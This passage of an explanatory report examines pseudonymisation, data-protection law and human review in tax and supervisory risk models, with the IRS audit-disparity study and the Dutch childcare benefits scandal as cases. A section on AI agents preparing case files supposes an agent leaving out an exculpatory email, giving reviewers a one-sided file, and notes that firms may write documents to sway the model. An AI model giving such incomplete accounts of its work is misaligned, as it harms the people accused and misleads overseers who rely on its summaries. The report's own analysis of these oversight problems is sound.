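In Britain, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who removed the identifiers. The penalty is a fine. If the former waiter who now works for the software supplier searched the coded file for Berg's row, he could be committing this offence even if he never used the key.

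The Act provides defences, including that the re-identification was necessary to prevent or detect crime, required by law, or justified in the public interest. Researchers who test whether the coding works can also have a defence if they promptly report what they find.

The offence deters outsiders and rogue employees but does little to restrain the authority itself. A tax agency is normally the controller that removed the names, so it can consent to its own officials restoring them. Ordinary data protection rules and the agency's internal controls govern whether an official had a good enough reason to look up Berg.

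### What the authority still owes people

**Legal basis.** A tax agency needs a legal basis for using personal data, normally a task that the law gives it. Pseudonymising the data doesn't supply one. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the EDPB's draft guidelines say that pseudonymisation can make it easier to rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that weighs an organisation's needs against people's rights. This mainly helps companies, because the GDPR does not let public authorities use that basis for their official tasks.

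An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use them for another. The GDPR lists pseudonymisation among the safeguards to consider when deciding whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. Pseudonymising old tax returns could therefore help a tax agency justify training a model on them. It would do much less to justify sending the model's scores to a benefits agency, which would need the names to use them.

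**Access.** People keep their right to see pseudonymised data about themselves unless the controller can show that it cannot identify them, as PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* explains. An agency with a working key would find that hard to show. If Berg asks for her data, the agency has to find K7-2093 and give her the record, unless national law restricts the right, as Italian law does for some taxpayers.

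**Information about recipients.** After *EDPS v SRB*, the agency must tell Berg who will receive the data it collects from her, even if a recipient sees only codes. It can normally name categories of recipient instead of each organisation. The judgment concerned data that people supplied themselves, as Berg does in her tax return. Her card receipts come from a payment provider, and the GDPR has separate rules for data from third parties. Under these rules, the agency does not have to inform her if a law expressly requires it to obtain the data and protects people's interests.

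The agency must protect both the pseudonymised file and the key that links it to people. If thieves get both, the agency may have to notify the privacy regulator and the people concerned. If they get only the file, the agency has to consider whether they could recognise people from the details. A recipient that believed its copy was anonymous may also have to reconsider whether it is after a leak elsewhere.

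Under the EDPB's draft, controllers also should not describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable. A regulator misleads the public if it says its model uses anonymous data when one of its own units can restore every name.

### Companies and professional secrecy

The GDPR does not protect companies, so Harbour Savings can't use it to find out which researchers received its liquidity figures or to object to the use of those figures. The main protection for such data is professional secrecy, supervisors' legal duty not to disclose confidential information they obtain through their work.

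EU banking law imposes this duty on everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, and on auditors and experts acting for it. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. Exceptions include criminal cases and exchanges with certain other authorities. A supervisor may use the information only to carry out its duties.

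Replacing a bank's name with a code does not satisfy this rule if its total assets reveal which bank it is, as they did with Harbour Savings. A supervisor that wants outside help with such a file therefore has to bring the helper within the duty of secrecy or find a legal exception, even if it has removed the names.

In *Baumeister* (C-15/16, 2018), an investor asked BaFin, the German financial regulator, for documents about a firm that had defrauded its customers. The CJEU held that information in a supervisor's files is confidential only if it is not public and disclosing it would probably harm the firm, someone else or the supervisory system. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the firm shows they are still essential to its commercial position. Other information may stay confidential for longer to protect supervision.

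With some exceptions, British financial services law forbids the FCA and anyone who receives confidential information from it from disclosing that information without consent. Breaking this rule can lead to up to two years in prison, a heavier penalty than for re-identifying a person. British tax officials also commit an offence if they unlawfully disclose information that names a taxpayer or lets others deduce who it is, whether the taxpayer is a person or a company.

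Secrecy mainly limits who outside the authority can learn something. It generally gives a firm no right to see its record, correct a mistake in it or be told that a supplier has processed it. A firm may therefore discover an error in its record only when the authority acts on it.

### The sole trader

Because Berg is a sole trader, the tax agency owes her data protection as well as tax secrecy. If she had set up a company, it would be less clear whether the agency owed her both.

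In *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of farmers who received EU subsidies, the CJEU held that a company could claim protection for personal data only if its official title identified one or more people. "Anna Berg Ltd" would meet that test, while "Mill Street Catering Ltd" would not. But other information can also link a company to its owner. Under the EDPB's draft, information about a company can relate to a person because of its content, the purpose it is used for, or its effect on that person. The draft gives the example of a house whose value an authority uses to work out the owner's taxes.

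If the agency analysed Mill Street Catering's accounts to check whether Berg had taken out money without declaring it, the accounts would become data about her. If it checked only whether the company had paid the right sales tax, the link would be weaker, although as the sole owner and manager she would still have to answer the auditor's questions. The draft requires a concrete possibility that the processing could lead to the individual being treated differently, and it is uncertain how far that test applies to small companies' data.

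Most tax and supervisory files cover sole traders, small companies and large ones. Under the EDPB's draft, a controller should treat a mixed dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the personal and non-personal parts separately. An agency could move the large companies into their own file, but sorting thousands of small ones by how closely they are tied to an owner would take a lot of work and produce many mistakes. Applying the GDPR's safeguards to every small business in the file is usually simpler.

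## What can go wrong when both safeguards are in place?

A regulator can keep checking the wrong people even when both safeguards work as intended. The model selects people by the same criteria after their names are replaced, and reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot tell whom it missed. The safeguards can also conflict, because reviewers often need the details that pseudonymisation hides.

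### Bias without names

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, so its models can't use it. Yet the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, as Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). They analysed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and some 780,000 audits.

The researchers could not observe race either, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability *b* that the person was Black. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they took weighted averages, in which someone with a 60% probability of being Black counts 60% towards the audit rate for Black taxpayers and 40% towards the rate for everyone else. Second, they fitted a straight line relating audits to *b* and compared its value at *b*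 = 1 with its value at *b* = 0.

Let *D* be the true gap, *Y* whether the IRS audited a return, and *B* whether the taxpayer is Black. In large samples, the two estimates are:

weighted average = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

straight line = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

Here E is an average, Var measures how much something varies, and Cov is positive when two things tend to rise together. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the weighted average understates the true gap and the straight line overstates it. Both were positive among the roughly 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers could match to voter records from North Carolina,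 where most voters had stated their race. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large when the IRS audits only 0.54% of returns.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits. A programme selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns automatically, with no manual review. Around two-thirds of EITC audits began before the IRS had paid the refund, so a flag could leave a poor family waiting for money.

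The main cause seems to have been the model's target. The IRS had designed it to find overclaimed credits, but the largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the EITC. Black claimants were less likely to be in that group and more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. When they aimed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, Black claimants faced fewer audits than other claimants. This approach would also have recovered more money, though each audit would have cost more.

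Human review of each flag would probably not have solved the problem. An official who opened a flagged return would often have found a real overclaim and confirmed the flag. Nothing in the file would have shown that the agency was looking for the wrong kind of error. Removing names could also have hidden the racial disparity, because the researchers needed names and addresses to estimate race. Economists at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, handled the identifiable data and passed anonymised results to the rest of the team. Other agencies could divide the work the same way.

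The Treasury had set up an advisory committee on racial disparities shortly before the study came out in January 2023, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. In May, the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the findings. In September, he announced a substantial cut in audits by letter focused on the EITC and certain other credits, and said the agency would also test changes to how it selects returns. It is unclear how far this has narrowed the gap.

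### How past inspections mislead a model

A model trained on past inspections has data only on what inspectors found in the places they visited. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 restaurants, and 100 in each under-declare their sales. Last year the tax agency carried out 80 random audits in the Harbour district, where Anna Berg has her restaurant, and 20 in the Hill district.

| | Harbour | Hill |
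|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under-declarers | 100 | 100 |
| Audits last year | 80 | 20 |
| Under-declarers found | 8 | 2 |
| Share found, if unaudited restaurants count as honest | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Share found among audited restaurants | 10% | 10% |

If the agency labels every unaudited restaurant as honest, the model learns that Harbour is four times as risky as Hill. If the agency then divides its next 100 audits in proportion to this risk, it will send 80 to Harbour again and find the same pattern. If it instead audits only the restaurants with the highest scores, it may stop visiting Hill altogether.

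Training only on audited restaurants corrects the error in this example because the agency chose them at random within each district. But real agencies mostly audit cases that already look suspicious. If inspectors go to Hill only after a tip-off, a high share of the restaurants they audit will be offenders, and the model may overestimate the risk in Hill.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice any of this, because they keep seeing flags from Harbour and many of them are correct. Each confirmed flag becomes another training example. If the agency also uses dismissed flags as examples of honest restaurants, it teaches the model the reviewers' mistakes. Pseudonymisation doesn't help either, because the coded record still contains the district.

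### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Findings from earlier checks also shaped a risk model in the Netherlands. The benefits department of the Dutch tax service pays part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications from 0 to 1 for the risk that they were incorrect. The model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department had included nationality because of what earlier checks had found, according to the Dutch data protection authority's decision to impose a fine, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

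Each month staff manually reviewed the 100 childcare benefit applications with the highest scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that these reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they lacked the information they needed to question it. They could see the applicant's nationality, which partly determines whether a person is entitled to the benefit but could also encourage prejudice.

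A review by the Dutch tax service could delay payment and lead to a request for documents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who asked which documents were missing and got no answer. Some had to repay large sums at once because of a missing signature or a late payment. The tax service also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover money whether or not an accusation was right. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

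The model can explain only part of this. It sent reviewers 100 applications a month, or about 1,200 a year, far too few to account for most of the accusations. Harsh recovery rules and a separate search for organised fraud also did great damage. In that search, staff once requested data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality and got a list of 6,074 people who had applied for childcare benefit.

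The data protection authority concluded that the department's use of nationality in the model and in its search for organised fraud was unlawful and discriminatory. The department had also unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It removed nationality from the model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. In 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports.

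Neither the IRS nor the Dutch department had both safeguards. The IRS did not record race, but it selected most EITC audits without human review. The Dutch department had human reviewers but did not hide identities from them. Adding the missing safeguard in each case would probably have changed little. Replacing names with codes would have left the nationality indicator in the Dutch model, and reviewers at the IRS would have confirmed many of the overclaims.

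The Dutch tax service is still trying to show that its human reviews are meaningful. In August 2025 the authority said it could not establish whether the service complied with Article 22 of the GDPR. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) lists the authority's three concerns: selection criteria were poorly justified, there were no regular checks for discrimination, and human intervention was not always meaningful or the service could not prove that it was. The service is now testing more than 100 automated selection tools. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the service still failed on ten of the twelve points the authority had examined, including human intervention and records of who looks at which data. A spokesperson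 expected fixing everything to take several more years.

### Should the reviewer see the name?

Pseudonymised data can make human review less effective. An official who knows a business only as K7-2093 can notice that someone entered the same card receipts twice, but can't telephone the owner, learn that a bakery borrowed her card terminal, or recall that a colleague visited last month. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores partly because they could look up families' original records, which a reviewer with only the coded file can't do.

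Restoring the name gives the official this context but also allows prejudice to affect the decision. In the Dutch case, some of that prejudice was official policy. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found managers had told tax staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. A second reviewer following the same instructions would have offered little protection.

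Pseudonymised records can also reveal a person's background. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. Its inputs included the languages people spoke and how well they spoke Dutch, which can stand in for ethnicity. A tax official may similarly be able to infer something about a restaurant owner's background from the restaurant's district and type of food.

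One compromise is to review each flag in two stages. The first official sees the coded record and can dismiss a flag only for an error visible in the data. A second official then sees the name and investigates the remaining cases. In the restaurant example, officials who saw names dismissed ten of the 24 wrong flags and five of the 36 right ones. Suppose that six of those ten wrong flags came from visible errors, such as receipts entered twice:

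| Arrangement | Wrong flags dismissed | Right flags dismissed | Names restored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded records only | 6 | 0 | 54, after review | Nobody can check the owner's explanation |
| One review with names | 10 | 5 | 60 | Prejudice may leave no trace |
| Two stages | 10 | 5 | 54 | Slower, and the second official may rely on the first |

On these figures, the second stage clears four more innocent owners than reviewing coded records alone, but it also clears five who under-declared. The two stages together dismiss the same flags as a single review with names, while keeping six owners' names from being restored. That is a small gain for the extra work. The gain would be larger if more of the wrong flags came from plain data errors.

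The better argument for two stages is that they can expose prejudice. The first official could grade the strength of every flag before anyone sees a name. The agency could then check whether the second official pursues weak flags more often against some groups than others. A single review would not allow this check because there would be no earlier judgement to compare. A difference between groups would give the agency specific files to re-examine, though it would not prove prejudice, since the second official has more information.

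An agency could also keep the name hidden for longer by having the unit that holds the key pass on the reviewer's questions. The reviewer would ask K7-2093 why card receipts exceeded sales, and the unit would put the question to Berg and return her answer without identifying details such as the bakery's name and address. This would slow every case, and the answer might make little sense without those details. This arrangement may be worthwhile only where officials have a record of treating some groups unfairly.

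### When an AI agent prepares the file

Reviewers would face a different problem if an AI agent assembled the case file, which the FCA is considering. An FCA investigation could bring in hundreds of complete email accounts, according to the lawyer quoted in Hickman and Rose's *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay in The Guardian on FCA’s AI contract* (2026). No official can read all of that, but an agent can search it and pick out, say, 20 documents.

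The official can judge whether those 20 documents support the flag, but can't tell whether another document in the file provides an innocent explanation. Suppose the baker once emailed Berg to thank her for lending him the card terminal. If the agent leaves the email out because it doesn't mention sales, the official will see a consistent case against Berg and may reasonably approve it. The record will then suggest that the official carefully reviewed the whole file, when they saw only 20 documents.

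Pseudonymisation makes this mistake more likely. If the agency has removed names from the emails, "thanks for the terminal, Anna" becomes "thanks for the terminal", and the agent may be unable to connect it with K7-2093. Leaving the names in would help the agent find evidence in Berg's favour but would also expose everyone else in the correspondence. Firms may also write documents to influence the model's assessment, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may not notice.

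Agents could still improve on current practice, since an official without one might sample a few documents and miss the same email. But the agency needs to know what the agent left out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable record from source data to final action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The agency could use this record to check whether the agent had opened the baker's email, but not whether it had identified why the email mattered.

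The agency could also tell a second agent to look only for innocent explanations. Two agents that run on the same model may overlook the same things, so officials should sometimes build a file themselves from the original records and compare it with the agent's version. This would be slow, but doing it for a small random sample of cases would show how often the agent omits something that would have changed the decision.

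### Checks beyond the individual flag

Auditing unflagged cases at random can show what a model misses, but only if the sample is large enough. In the restaurant example, 14 of the 940 unflagged restaurants were under-declarers. If the agency audited 100 of the 940 at random, it would find one or two under-declarers on average and would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none. It would need a larger sample or several years of results. Elzayn and colleagues combined five years of random audits for this reason.

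Almost everyone in a random sample will be innocent, so the agency should keep the checks as light as it can. The results are still worth the burden, because they also give the model training examples that don't depend on where inspectors went before. In the two-district example, 50 random audits in each district would show that both had the same risk.

Publishing override rates and the results of random checks for each group would show disparities that aren't visible in any single file. This may require sensitive data that the agency doesn't normally use. The Dutch data protection authority accepts that the tax service may use such data in exceptional cases to test for discrimination (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*). A separate unit should run the test so that the reviewers don't see the sensitive data.

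Amnesty International wants governments to list their algorithms in a public register, and the Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022. A useful entry would include what the model predicts, which kinds of data it uses and what the reviewer can see. The agency could keep the exact thresholds secret so that people can't adjust their tax returns to avoid being flagged.

A register entry listing "Dutch nationality: yes/no" would probably have caused an outcry years before the scandal broke. But a register only helps if its entries are accurate. In July 2017 the tax service told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks, and it did not correct this until 2019. An outside body therefore needs the power to compare the entry with the model. Registers also can't replace outcome data. The IRS had publicly stated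 that its EITC model targeted overclaimed credits, but researchers needed access to tax records to show how that choice affected Black taxpayers.

People can't challenge a flag they don't know about. Two Dutch citizens who asked whether they were on the tax service's blacklists had to go to the country's highest general administrative court. In September 2026 the court ordered the finance minister to decide again, partly because he had not searched a closed-off data vault, according to the Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026).

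Firms can also go to court, but they may lose. In July 2026 a court in The Hague allowed the tax service to keep selecting businesses for checks with a model called OB Negatief. The court found that the model complied with the GDPR and included human control, and saw no evidence of discrimination, according to Drimble's *Algoritmische selectie door de fiscus door de rechterlijke toets* (2026). The ruling does not necessarily conflict with the data protection authority's criticism four months later, since the court ruled on one model and the authority assessed the whole service. But a business would struggle to prove discrimination without the outcome data, which only the tax service holds.

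After a successful challenge, the agency should also correct its data. If Berg proves that the bakery used her terminal, the agency should correct the card receipts in her record and the label that the model learns from. Otherwise, the model may flag her again next year. The agency has to make the same correction in every coded copy, so it must keep the keys for as long as those copies are in use.
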